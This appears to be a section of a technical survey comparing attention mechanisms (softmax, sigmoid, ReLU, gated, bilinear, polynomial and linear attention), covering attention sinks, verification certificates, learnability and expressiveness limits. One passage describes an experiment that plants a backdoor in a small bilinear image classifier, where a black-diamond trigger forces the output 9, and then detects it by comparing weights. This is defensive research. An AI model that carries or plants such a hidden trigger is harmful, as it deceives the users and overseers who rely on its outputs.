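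Ran-Milo proves that softmax makes sinks unavoidable in a task modelled on these heads. The input begins with a special first token, and one later token, at a random position, is the trigger. Each token vector has three entries that mark the token as first, trigger or ordinary, and at least two content entries. The content of every token after the first is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the first, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. For example, if the first token is followed by tokens with contents 2, 4 and 6, and the last is the trigger, the content part of the output should be 0, 0, 0 and 4.

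The error η is the largest distance between the actual and required outputs, over all positions and all possible inputs. The theorem for a single softmax head is that for any positive ε and δ, every model with a small enough η has a sink. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every position except the trigger gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to the first token.

The proof is by contradiction:

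1. At the first position, the head can attend only to the first token and must output zero. That token's value must therefore be almost zero.
2. Suppose that, in a non-negligible share of inputs, an ordinary token receives a weight of at least γ at a position where the output should be zero. Its value must then be almost zero too, with a length of at most 4η/γ. Other tokens cannot hide a larger value by cancelling it, because the output must also be zero in shorter inputs without those tokens, where the softmax weight is at least as large.
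3. Since this happens in a non-negligible share of inputs, there must be two such tokens that differ noticeably in only one content entry.
4. Place each of these tokens in turn between the first token and a trigger. The required outputs differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But their values are almost zero, so swapping them can only rescale the trigger's own contribution. With at least two content entries to choose from, the proof can pick a difference that rescaling cannot produce.

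The head also cannot use the trigger as a sink at later positions, because the trigger's value must be large for the head to produce the average. Ran-Milo notes that the argument applies to any attention whose weights sum to at least some fixed positive amount and never increase when a token is added. Sparsemax meets both conditions, so it should need a sink as well.

For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions, without identifying which layer. The trigger must be at the third position or later, and the result again holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof also requires the error to shrink in proportion to ε^L, where L is the number of layers. For ε = 0.1 and 12 layers, this factor is one trillionth, so the theorem has little bearing on deep models with realistic errors. It also covers only layers made up of attention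 alone, without feed-forward networks or the usual step of adding each layer's output to its input.

ReLU attention can solve the same task exactly without a sink. In Ran-Milo's construction, the score is 1 if the attending token is the trigger and the attended token is not the first, and 0 otherwise. At non-trigger positions, all the weights are 0, so the output is zero. If the trigger is at position 4, dividing the scores by the number of tokens after the first gives weights of (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the output is the average over tokens 2 to 4.

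Ran-Milo trained small models on inputs of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test inputs with the trigger at position 8, a single softmax head put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger, while a ReLU head with similar accuracy put almost none there. Every head in a two-layer, two-head softmax model formed a sink. Only some heads did in a four-layer, four-head softmax model, which fits the weaker theorem. No ReLU model formed a sink. Softmax therefore causes the sinks in this task, and the ReLU solution shows that the task does not require softmax.

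### Training without softmax

Ramapuram and colleagues tested sigmoid attention on images, speech and text. They found that the main problem was large outputs from the heads early in training. The −ln *n* bias makes these outputs smaller. The table shows average scores on nine English-language benchmarks.

| Language model | Input length | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2,048 | 49.4% | 49.5% |
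| 1 billion parameters | 4,096 | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, extra normalisation | 4,096 | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, extra normalisation | 4,096 | 59.0% | 59.6% |

These small differences suggest that the two functions perform about equally well. At 4,096 tokens, however, sigmoid attention needed an extra normalisation step on the attention output to prevent slight instability. This matters for verification because the normalisation introduces a new shared denominator in place of the one removed with softmax.

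In speech recognition with 255-million-parameter models, sigmoid attention made about as many errors as softmax attention. Training was unstable without normalised queries and keys, although a learnable bias starting at −10 also prevented the instability in some models. ReLU attention was unstable and less accurate on speech, but it matched the other functions on images when the model had the same stabilising layers.

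Later comparisons on text are less favourable. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) found little difference between softmax, ReLU and sigmoid attention at 1,000 tokens. On longer texts, the loss of three ReLU designs rose from about 3.2 to between 6.5 and 10.7, and basic sigmoid attention did even worse, while softmax stayed relatively stable. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) compares softmax with a ReLU variant that uses sorting and needs less computation. Softmax reached a lower loss in encoders trained to fill in missing words in 512-token texts.

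*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) helps separate the exponential's role from the denominator's. In language models based on Llama 2, replacing the denominator with a vector norm gave almost exactly the same loss as softmax, while a learned gate gave a slightly higher loss. This suggests that the weights do not need to sum to one, but some rescaling that depends on the input seems to help.

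The strongest recent results for sigmoid attention come from biology. In *Better Models, Faster Training*, Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 160 million parameters on data from 131.6 million cells, treating each active gene as a token. Sigmoid attention had a lower validation loss than softmax on all six held-out datasets, with both 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They suggest this is because several genes can regulate the same gene at once, and one sigmoid weight can rise without lowering the others. The 25% improvement they report in separating cell types comes from only one of the datasets, on heart tissue.

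They also trained both kinds of model on inputs of 8,192 tokens without gradient clipping, the usual limit on the size of each training update. The softmax model failed after about 55,600 steps, when its gradients grew from about 100 to 1.6 million. The sigmoid model completed all 80,000 steps. Both kinds trained smoothly with clipping and shorter inputs, so the test shows that sigmoid attention has a larger margin of stability, not that softmax is unusable.

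### Gated softmax attention

A model can also avoid sinks while keeping softmax. Qiu and colleagues multiply each head's output by a gate, a sigmoid of the current token's vector. If the gate is 0.1, the output of 2.64 in the running example becomes 0.264. The head can therefore contribute almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

In their 15-billion-parameter model, which uses about 2.5 billion parameters for each token, gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. After training on 400 billion tokens, perplexity was 5.76 with gating, compared with 6.03 without it and 5.95 when a similar number of parameters was added elsewhere. When they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could not switch a head off, the first token still received 45.1% of the attention. This supports Ran-Milo's explanation that sinks let a head do nothing.

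Gating also stabilised training. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, training at a high learning rate failed only without the gate. Qiu and colleagues then extended the context length of 28-layer models of the same size from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8% on the RULER long-text tests and the ungated one 31.7%. Some deployed language models now use gated attention, but it does not make verification easier, because it keeps softmax and both products and adds a sigmoid and another product that depends on the input.

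## Bilinear and polynomial attention

ReLU and sigmoid attention apply a separate function to each score. That function can also be a polynomial, and the simplest useful choice is to square each score:

$$a_j = s_j^2$$

In the running example, squaring the scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 gives weights of 1, 0.25 and 0 and an output of 4.5. The weights sum to 1.25, so the output can exceed the largest value, which is 4. Squaring ignores the sign, so a score of −1 gets as much weight as a score of 1.

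Bilinear attention gives each head two sets of queries and keys, and multiplies the two scores:

$$a_j = s_j\,s'_j$$

If the second set of scores is (0.5, −1, 2), the weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0) and the output is 1. A negative weight subtracts a token's value. Squaring the scores is the special case where both sets are the same.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) points out that the output of such a head is a polynomial of degree 5 in the token vectors. Each of the two scores contributes two factors, and the value contributes the fifth.

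The feed-forward network must also change for the whole model to be a polynomial. A bilinear feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector separately by two matrices, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix. SwiGLU, a common feed-forward layer in language models, does the same but passes one of the two results through a smooth activation function before multiplying them. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), bilinear layers perform slightly worse than SwiGLU and better than ReLU, and fine-tuning can convert an existing language model to use them.

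### Reading a layer from its weights

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) proposed these layers because they make a transformer's computation easier to write out. Suppose a layer has one hidden unit, which computes

$$(2x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1^2 - x_1x_2 - x_2^2$$

The coefficients 2, −1 and −1 come directly from the weights and describe the layer on every input. A ReLU layer has no single formula like this because different inputs activate different units.

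Eigendecomposition rewrites any quadratic formula like this one as a sum of squares along perpendicular directions. Here it gives approximately

$$2.08\,(0.99x_1 - 0.16x_2)^2 - 1.08\,(0.16x_1 + 0.99x_2)^2$$

The first direction raises the output and the second lowers it. For inputs of length 1, the output therefore ranges from −1.08 to 2.08 and reaches both limits. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) applies this method to trained feed-forward layers and finds interpretable components without running the models on any input. But polynomials of higher degree, such as those in bilinear attention, generally can't be decomposed into perpendicular directions in this way.

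### Comparing two networks

Different weights can define the same polynomial. Swapping the two factors in the example leaves the function unchanged but changes the table of products of their weights. The cosine similarity between the tables before and after the swap is only 0.1. Averaging each table's entries for *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₂*x*₁ raises the similarity to 1.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend this idea to polynomials of any degree and call the result tensor similarity. They prove that it equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by the same positive number does not change which output is highest, so a similarity of 1 proves that two classifiers choose the same class for every input.

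Their preferred version weights the coefficients to reflect the networks' average behaviour on normally distributed random inputs. For a single layer, the same calculation gives the exact mean squared difference between two networks on such inputs. If that is 0.01, the two networks' outputs can differ by 1 or more on at most 1% of the inputs. However, random vectors do not resemble text, and a similarity just below 1 does not limit how much the networks can differ on the worst input.

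Deeper networks are harder to compare because the polynomial degrees of their layers multiply. Two layers of bilinear attention give a polynomial of degree 25. Twelve blocks, each with bilinear attention and a bilinear feed-forward layer, give a polynomial of degree 10¹². A general polynomial in 768 variables already has about 296,000 coefficients at degree 2 and 2.3 trillion at degree 5.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two networks layer by layer, using the result for each layer to compare the next, so they don't have to write the polynomial out. This method can average over reorderings only within each layer, which weakens the theorem for deep networks. For example, one network might compute *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₃*x*₄ and then multiply them, while another computes *x*₁*x*₃ and *x*₂*x*₄ and multiplies those. The two functions are identical, but their layer-by-layer similarity is 0. A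 similarity of 1 still proves that two deep networks are equivalent up to scale, but networks with a low similarity may also be equivalent.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a one-layer bilinear model to read house numbers, then added a backdoor that made it output 9 whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared how sharply each similarity measure separated the versions of the model saved before and after the attack. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09, while tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9.

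This detects a change even when the trigger is unknown, but it requires an earlier version of the model that is known to be clean. It also does not show whether the change is harmful. Adding the digit 9 to the training data in the ordinary way sharply changed the similarity for that output too.

The largest model tested was a language model with 2.9 million parameters, two layers of bilinear attention and no feed-forward layers. Tensor similarity showed distinct phases in its training that other measures showed less clearly. This result describes how the model developed during training and does not prove anything about its outputs.

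### The training cost of bilinear attention

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones. Part of their evidence comes from a coauthor, Logan Riggs, who trained four language models with about 500 million parameters on web text. Each model combined softmax or bilinear attention with SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers, and Riggs measured how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

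Changing the feed-forward layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data than the standard one. In models closer to the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

Several things could have affected the comparison:

- The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters, because each head needs a second set of query and key matrices. Riggs tried a softmax variant with similar extra matrices as a control, but it trained so badly that it was no use for comparison.
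- The training code had been tuned for softmax models of GPT-2 small's size. This could explain the poor results at that size, so the improvement at 500 million parameters doesn't show that bilinear attention scales better.
- Softmax ran much faster because it had an optimised implementation. Riggs assumed equal time per step.
- With one model per combination and one target loss, the experiment cannot show how much the results vary between runs, or whether the gap grows with more training.

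Riggs also normalised the queries and keys, so the models were not strictly polynomials. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues analysed doesn't do this, but it does divide by a single number, computed from the first token, just before the output matrix. The evidence about capability therefore comes from models that are harder to analyse than the one they studied.

### The rank limit

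Bilinear attention is less expressive than softmax in long texts. For keys with two entries, the squared dot product expands to

$$(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)^2 = q_1^2k_1^2 + 2q_1q_2k_1k_2 + q_2^2k_2^2$$

The attention score is the dot product of two longer vectors, one computed only from the query and the other only from the key. If each key has *d* entries, bilinear attention needs at most *d*² entries in each longer vector. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) gives the exact number for plain powers of the query-key dot product. For squaring, it is *d*(*d* + 1)/2, because *q*₁*q*₂ and *q*₂*q*₁ are equal, so they share one entry.

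An attention matrix has one row of weights for each token that attends. Its rank is the largest number of independent rows, meaning rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. In polynomial attention, the rank can't exceed the length of the expanded query and key vectors. For example, if queries and keys have only one entry, squared attention gives token *j* a weight of *q*²*k*ⱼ², so every query produces the same pattern, scaled by *q*². Softmax has no such cap, because the exponential contains every power of the score and no vectors of finite length can reproduce it. Its attention matrix can have as many independent rows as there are tokens.

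For keys with 64 entries, the rank limit is 4,096 for bilinear attention and 2,080 for squaring, so it matters only in texts with more tokens than that. In a model that generates text from left to right, hiding later tokens can raise the rank, and the limit then applies to later tokens attending to a block of earlier ones. The small language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has 32 entries per key, which gives a limit of 1,024, but it processes only 512 tokens at a time. We therefore can't tell from its results how much the limit hurts performance.

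The same expansion can save computation, because the model can add up the products of expanded keys and values once and reuse the sum for every query instead of comparing every pair of tokens. With 128 entries per key, this takes less computation than the usual method for sequences longer than about 16,000 tokens.

### Higher powers

Raising the power lifts the rank limit and sharpens the attention. Kacham, Mirrokni and Zhong (2023), in *PolySketchFormer*, trained language models with weights of

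$$a_j = \frac{s_j^{\,p}}{1 + s_1^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}$$

where *p* is even. With *p* = 4, the running example gives weights of about (0.48, 0.03, 0) and an output of 2. They also apply layer normalisation to the queries and keys, which the example leaves out. They tested degree 2 as well, but found quality comparable to softmax only from degree 4 upwards. The table shows perplexity on web text.

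| Model size | Softmax | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 million parameters | 17.81 | 18.18 | 17.77 |
| About 300 million parameters | 13.98 | 14.29 | 14.14 |
| About 700 million parameters | 12.71 | 12.82 | 12.85 |

The polynomial models are at most about 2% worse, but their attention weights are ratios of polynomials because the formula keeps a shared denominator, and layer normalisation adds a square root. Exact degree-4 attention with 64 entries per key would also need expanded vectors with up to 64⁴ (about 17 million) entries. The fast version uses much shorter approximations. The best of these use small trained neural networks, which make the model even harder to write as a polynomial.

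Saratchandran and colleagues drop the denominator and use the cube of the score, divided by √*n*, so a negative score gives a negative weight. They chose this function based on their theory that softmax works well because it limits the overall size of the attention matrix. They prove that, for random inputs and weights, this size grows on average no faster than √*n* with the scaled cube, as it does with softmax. The proof covers a model only at the start of training.

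With a standard image transformer on ImageNet, softmax reached 80.3% accuracy, the scaled cube 80.2%, and the unscaled cube 78.1%. An object-detection model with the unscaled cube did not converge in training. These results support the view that attention weights need a suitable scale but need not be positive or sum to one. They do not show that softmax works only because it limits the size of the weights. The tests stop at 100 million parameters and do not include language modelling.

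Saratchandran and colleagues found that models using powers above 3 trained badly, because high powers of small scores are almost zero and so are their gradients. Kacham and colleagues succeeded with powers of 4 and 8, perhaps because their normalisation and shared denominator keep the weights from becoming too small.

### From analysis to certificates

Tarski's result guarantees that a complete verification algorithm exists for a polynomial model, as it does for sparsemax and ReLU attention. This remains true with normalisation, because extra variables can turn divisions and square roots into polynomial constraints. But a normalised model no longer has the simple description by coefficients that eigendecomposition and tensor similarity depend on.

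Bounding the output may be no easier in practice. Bilinear attention doubles the number of query-key products and multiplies the two scores together. Ataei's hardness proof should also apply to squared scores. In its construction, reversing the sign of the query reverses the sign of the score, so the largest square occurs at the same inputs as the largest score.

Squared attention is also more sensitive to its scores. If each score in the running example can move by up to 0.1, interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum output, 5.56, as it does for ReLU attention. But that maximum is 24% above the original output of 4.5, while the same changes raise softmax's output by only about 5%.

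Polynomial attention also has no global Lipschitz constant. If a single number *x* is its own query, key and value, squared attention returns *x*⁵, whose slope is 5 at *x* = 1 and 50,000 at *x* = 10. No polynomial of degree 2 or more has a global Lipschitz constant, so a bilinear feed-forward layer lacks one too, whereas a ReLU feed-forward layer has one. Normalising the tokens would limit their size, but the model would no longer be a polynomial.

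Certificates exist for polynomial networks without attention. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) presents a complete verifier for image classifiers of this kind. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, compute the exact distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. At that point, two classes have equal scores and the distance is at a minimum. These conditions form a system of polynomial equations. Their algorithm starts from a simpler system with known solutions and gradually deforms it into this one, tracking every solution. The distance to the nearest real-valued solution is the certified radius.

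The number of solutions to track, including complex ones, shows how quickly depth makes this impractical. For *n* inputs and a polynomial of degree *D*, a sufficiently wide network has

$$D\left(1 + (D-1) + (D-1)^2 + \dots + (D-1)^{n-1}\right)$$

For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, one layer of squared units gives *D* = 2 and 1,568 solutions, and two layers give *D* = 4 and about 10³⁷⁴ solutions. These counts are also upper limits for bilinear layers, since a product of two numbers can be written as a difference of two squares. Narrow layers can reduce the count, but even a network with three inputs and hidden layers of three, three and two squared units has 328 solutions.

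Exact verification is realistic for a single bilinear layer because the margin of its answer over a rival answer is quadratic in the input. Ataei notes that when the input varies within a ball, a standard conic relaxation solves quadratic problems of this kind exactly. Adding attention or a second layer removes this property.

Alexandr and colleagues also studied a simple form of attention without softmax, in which each weight is the score itself. Its decision boundaries gave fewer solutions than general polynomials of degree 3, so the structure of attention makes verification somewhat easier. They measured this difficulty but did not certify a trained transformer. Nobody appears to have published a robustness or correctness certificate for a trained transformer with bilinear or polynomial attention.

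## Linear attention, what can be proved about it and what it cannot compute

Linear attention uses the simplest form of polynomial attention's running sum, so a head no longer has to store earlier keys and values. For the plainest version, a fast algorithm provably finds the best possible layer. However, a head without a list of earlier tokens cannot look back at them, which limits what the model can compute.

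### A fixed-size state

Softmax gives token *j* a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. Linear attention replaces that exponential with the dot product φ(*q*)·φ(*k*ⱼ), where the feature map φ is a function that turns one vector into another. The output is

$$y = \frac{\sum_j \bigl(\varphi(q)\cdot\varphi(k_j)\bigr)\,v_j}{\sum_j \varphi(q)\cdot\varphi(k_j)}$$

The factor φ(*q*) is the same in every term, so it can move outside both sums. What remains inside depends only on keys and values, and the head can add it up as it reads:

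$$S_n = S_{n-1} + \varphi(k_n)\,v_n^{\top}, \qquad z_n = z_{n-1} + \varphi(k_n), \qquad y = \frac{S_n^{\top}\varphi(q)}{z_n\cdot\varphi(q)}$$

*S* and *z* together are the head's state. In the running example, the query is (1, 1, 0, 0), the first two keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), and their values are 4 and 2. If φ leaves each vector unchanged, then after the first token *S* is 4 × (1, 1, 0, 0) = (4, 4, 0, 0) and *z* is (1, 1, 0, 0). The second token adds (2, 0, 2, 0) to *S* and its key to *z*, giving (6, 4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 0). The query's dot products with these are 10 and 3, so the output is 10/3, or about 3.33. The third token doesn't change the output, because its value is 0 and its key's dot product with the query is 0. Computing the attention weights directly gives (2/3, 1/3, 0) and the same output, whereas softmax gives 2.64.

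If keys and values have 64 entries each and the feature map keeps that length, the state has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 numbers. A softmax head stores 128 numbers for every token it has read, so it uses more memory than the linear head from the 33rd token on. Linear attention is called "linear" because its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The output of linear attention is nonlinear in the input. Without the denominator, and if φ leaves vectors unchanged, each output entry is a cubic polynomial in the input, because it multiplies a query, a key and a value. Verifying this version is much like verifying bilinear attention. A complete algorithm exists, but it must still handle both multiplications, finding the worst case should still be NP-hard, and there is no global Lipschitz constant.

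### Training as regression

The polynomial form also makes a guarantee about training possible. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (Yau et al., 2024) studies a single layer of linear attention with any number of heads and no denominator, feature map or feed-forward network. It merges each head's query and key matrices into one matrix *Q* and writes *V* for the head's value matrix.

If every token is a single number, one head computes

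$$y = VQ\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2)\,x_n$$

The parameters appear only as the product *VQ*. For the tokens 1, 2 and 3, the rest of the formula equals 14 × 3 = 42, so *VQ* must be 0.5 for the output to be 21. Many pairs of *V* and *Q* have this product, and the training loss is not convex in the pair. But fitting the product directly is ordinary linear regression, which a computer can solve exactly.

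The same substitution works for token vectors with *d* entries. Each feature is the product of two entries of a token, summed over all tokens and then multiplied by an entry of the last token. This gives *d*³ features and *d*⁴ unknown coefficients. After solving the regression, the algorithm arranges the coefficients in a *d*² by *d*² matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This produces at most *d*² patterns, each of which becomes one head.

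The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned layer's average squared error on new examples is at most ε higher than that of the best linear-attention layer with any number of heads. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to (*d*⁴ + log(1/δ))/ε, and the running time is also polynomial. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, but they need not come from linear attention.

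A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. At GPT-2 small's width of 768, the regression would have about 348 billion coefficients, and the resulting model could have up to 589,824 heads.

The substitution fails for softmax because the parameters are inside an exponential, and no finite list of features makes the output linear in the unknowns. According to the survey by Yau and colleagues, earlier guarantees for multi-head attention needed strong assumptions, such as frozen attention matrices, a favourable starting point, or data with independent random entries.

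A newer result for softmax is also limited. In *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026) train one softmax head to separate two normally distributed classes, in the limit of an infinitely long prompt. Unless the two class means are opposite, every point where the gradient vanishes is either optimal or a saddle from which training can descend further. But they prove convergence only from starting points near certain solutions or, for balanced classes with opposite means, from a special set of starting points. From other starting points, the parameters might grow without limit.

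### When the data determine the function

A model that fits its training data perfectly may still behave unexpectedly on other inputs. Yau and colleagues give a test that can rule this out for a linear-attention layer. The test computes the features of every training input, merges features that are always equal, and forms the matrix of their average products. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is positive, no combination of features is zero on the whole training set.

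If two linear-attention layers both fit the training data exactly, their difference is a combination of features that is zero on every training input, so all its coefficients must be zero. The two layers therefore compute the same function on every input, including texts longer than any in the training set. If a known procedure also fits the data and some linear-attention layer can express it, then every layer that fits the data exactly carries out that procedure on every input.

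This conclusion requires that some layer of the chosen kind fits the data exactly. With at least *d*² heads, passing the test also guarantees that all the best-fitting layers agree when none fits exactly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing the test proves nothing. If training stops slightly short of the best fit, small disagreements can remain. Because the output is cubic in the tokens, doubling every token makes these disagreements eight times as large.

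In one experiment, a single head had to look up a value by its key in a table of four random pairs. When the smallest eigenvalue was 0.06, models with one, two, four or eight heads, trained by ordinary gradient descent, all learned the true function. When the keys in each table were perpendicular unit vectors, and so were the values, the eigenvalue was 0 and the trained models computed functions far from the true one. Perpendicular keys make some features equal on every training input, so one can't tell from the data which of them matters.

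The other experiments are less direct. On data generated by a random linear-attention head, with token vectors of two or four entries, models with *d*² heads did about as well as the regression algorithm. Adding layers did not consistently help. The researchers also trained a four-layer transformer to simulate small state machines described in its input. The amount of data it needed seemed to grow more slowly than exponentially with the size of the machine, but the theorem does not cover four-layer models.

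They prove that one linear-attention layer, run repeatedly on its own output, can simulate any Turing machine (an abstract computer) described in its input, within fixed limits on the machine's size and running time. The required width grows with those limits. For a machine with two symbols and five states that runs for 100 steps on 10 symbols of input, the width is on the order of 10,000, and the regression would have about 10¹⁶ coefficients. Such a simulator is therefore learnable in principle, but nobody could run the regression at that scale.

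### What the state forgets

The fixed-size state also causes linear attention's main weakness. In the running example, two tokens with keys (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0) and (1, 0.25, 0.75, 0) and values 5 and 1 would have left the same *S* and *z*. Given the same later inputs, the head would then produce the same outputs for both histories.

Adding layers increases the memory but doesn't remove the limit. A model made only of left-to-right linear-attention layers makes a single pass over the text, and its total memory is the combined size of its states. With GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 16-bit numbers, that is about 9.6 million bits. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary can carry about 15.6 bits, so such a model could not repeat back every possible text of more than about 614,000 tokens, and trained models may lose information much sooner.

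A hybrid model mixes linear-attention layers with some full-attention layers, which can access every earlier token. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He et al., 2026) examines whether many linear layers can make up for a missing full-attention layer. Its result covers every linear layer that updates a fixed-size state, including newer designs such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet.

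The task is a chain of lookups. For two lookups, the prompt lists the second table, the first table, a starting number and a query, in that order. Suppose the starting number is 1, the first table turns 1 into 2, and the query is 1. The model must find the entry for the pair (1, 2) in the second table and output it. Because the query comes last, the model cannot combine the tables in advance without preparing for every possible query.

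Chen, Peng and Wu had proved that *L* + 1 full-attention layers are enough for *L* lookups, even if layer size grows only as a power of the logarithm of the prompt length. Ye and colleagues prove that *L* − 1 full layers fail, even if each is followed by 2 to the power of 3*L*² linear layers. For two lookups, this means that three full layers succeed, while one full layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails. Their proof also shows that two full layers followed by 4,096 linear ones fail. Two full layers alone were already known to be too few, so the new result is that the linear layers cannot replace a third full layer.

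The proof treats the model as a conversation between players, each of whom holds one table, the starting number or the query. With *H* heads per layer, head dimension *d* and *p* bits per number, the layers allow these messages:

- In a full-attention layer, each player can receive a reply from every player earlier in the prompt. The reply has 2*Hdp* bits for each token the receiving player holds.
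- In a linear layer, one message passes down the line from the first player to the last. It contains the state, so it has *Hd*(*d* + 1)*p* bits however long the tables are.

A table with four entries and four possible values for each has 256 versions. A seven-bit message can take only 128 values, so at least two versions must produce the same message. With much larger tables, the proof finds a large set of versions that produce identical messages throughout the conversation, for many choices of the other inputs. Some of these versions require different answers, but the player with the query receives the same information in each case, so it must give a wrong answer at least once. The proof builds this set in steps, each handling one more table and one more full layer.

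The theorem applies only if

$$Hdp \le n^{1/2^{4L+2}}$$

where *n* is the prompt length. For two lookups, the exponent is 1/1,024. Even if *Hdp* were only 2, the prompt would need at least 2¹⁰²⁴ tokens, or about 10³⁰⁸. With GPT-2 small's heads and 16-bit numbers, it would need about 10⁴¹⁸⁸. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the task is theoretical, but they also present the result as a justification for the limited gains that hybrids have shown on deep reasoning. At these lengths, it cannot explain how any existing model behaves.

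The limit also applies to a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A small one-layer model with full attention can solve the task if it writes out the intermediate results. Doing so helps a purely recurrent model less, because its state may no longer contain the tables. A hybrid has at least one layer that can attend to them again.

### Comparing every pair

Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, consider any model whose running time grows more slowly than the square of the input length. In their tasks, the model receives *n* documents, each represented by a list of zeros and ones that records which keywords it contains. The model must decide, for example, whether any pair's similarity is above a threshold, or whether any pair's is below one. In a simpler version, the orthogonal vectors problem, the model must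 decide whether any two documents have no keywords in common.

One softmax head with a small feed-forward network before and after it can solve these tasks. Alman and Yu's lower bound assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns logical formulas with *n* variables and at most *k* variables per clause. It states that, for large *k*, no algorithm can decide whether such a formula is satisfiable much faster than by trying all 2*ⁿ* assignments. If SETH is true, no algorithm can solve the similarity tasks in time *n*^(2−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, so no subquadratic model can solve them either.

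SETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that beats the conjectured limit for every fixed *k*, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic released a separate refutation. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation had appeared by late November. OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect on solving formulas. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. But Alman and Yu's proof of their lower bound assumes SETH, so it no longer supports the bound.

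The lower bound may still be true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) points out that refuting a hypothesis does not refute its consequences. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that the orthogonal vectors conjecture remains open. The conjecture is that no algorithm solves the orthogonal vectors problem in time *n*^(2−ε) for lists of every length proportional to log *n*. One softmax head solves this problem, so if the conjecture is true, the separation holds. Finding the least similar pair is at least as hard, because the lowest similarity is zero exactly when two documents share no keyword.

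There is less reason to trust the conjecture than there was a year ago. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refutes another hypothesis that had supported lower bounds for orthogonal vectors with longer lists, and describes several more that were refuted within weeks. In the conjecture's favor, Chukhin proves a nearly quadratic lower bound without assuming any hypothesis, but only for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers. Such circuits are too weak to add up long lists of numbers, as attention does.

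For a model made only of left-to-right linear-attention layers, a limit can be proved without any conjecture. If every earlier document contains one common keyword and exactly half of the others, the last document can be used to test whether a particular document appeared earlier, by containing exactly the keywords that document lacks. To answer correctly in every case, the model's state must record which documents have appeared, and a long enough list will not fit in a fixed amount of memory.

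ReLU attention can solve the orthogonal vectors problem exactly, so none of this requires softmax. A document with keyword list *x* has the key (*x*, 1) and the query (−*x*, 1). The score for two documents is then 1 minus the number of keywords they share, so it is positive only when they share none. For the documents (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), the first one's scores are −1, 0 and 1, and ReLU keeps only the match with the third. If every value is 1, a positive output means that such a pair exists. The head still compares every pair, so its running time is quadratic and the conjecture does not rule it out. But polynomial attention has a fixed-size state once its keys are expanded, so the memory limit applies to it on long enough texts.

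### Choosing between clusters

Gabet and colleagues give a separation that depends on neither memory nor running time. In their task, the prompt contains infinitely many noisy points from two clusters, and the model must estimate the original position of one more noisy point. The best estimate moves the point towards the centre of its cluster, so it depends on which cluster the point probably came from.

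Suppose the clusters are equally large, with centres at 3 and −3 along one axis, and that the noise and the spread within each cluster both have variance 1. A noisy point at 1 has about a 95% probability of belonging to the first cluster, and the best estimate of its original position is 1.86. One softmax head computes this estimate exactly, because its weights over the clusters can match these probabilities. When the two variances differ, two heads are necessary and sufficient. This theorem assumes round clusters with centres equally far from zero.

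In this setting, linear attention without a denominator can only multiply the point by a fixed matrix, no matter how many heads or layers it has. Its best estimate in the example is 10/11 of the observed position, or about 0.91. Gabet and colleagues prove that an error gap of this kind always remains.

The proof covers only stacks of attention layers, and a feed-forward network between them could supply the missing nonlinearity. The denominator also matters more than the exponential here. Gabet and colleagues show that any attention with positive weights and a shared denominator gives each cluster a share that can depend on the query. So their separation does not cover linear attention with a positive feature map and a denominator, although nobody has shown that this version reaches the best estimate.

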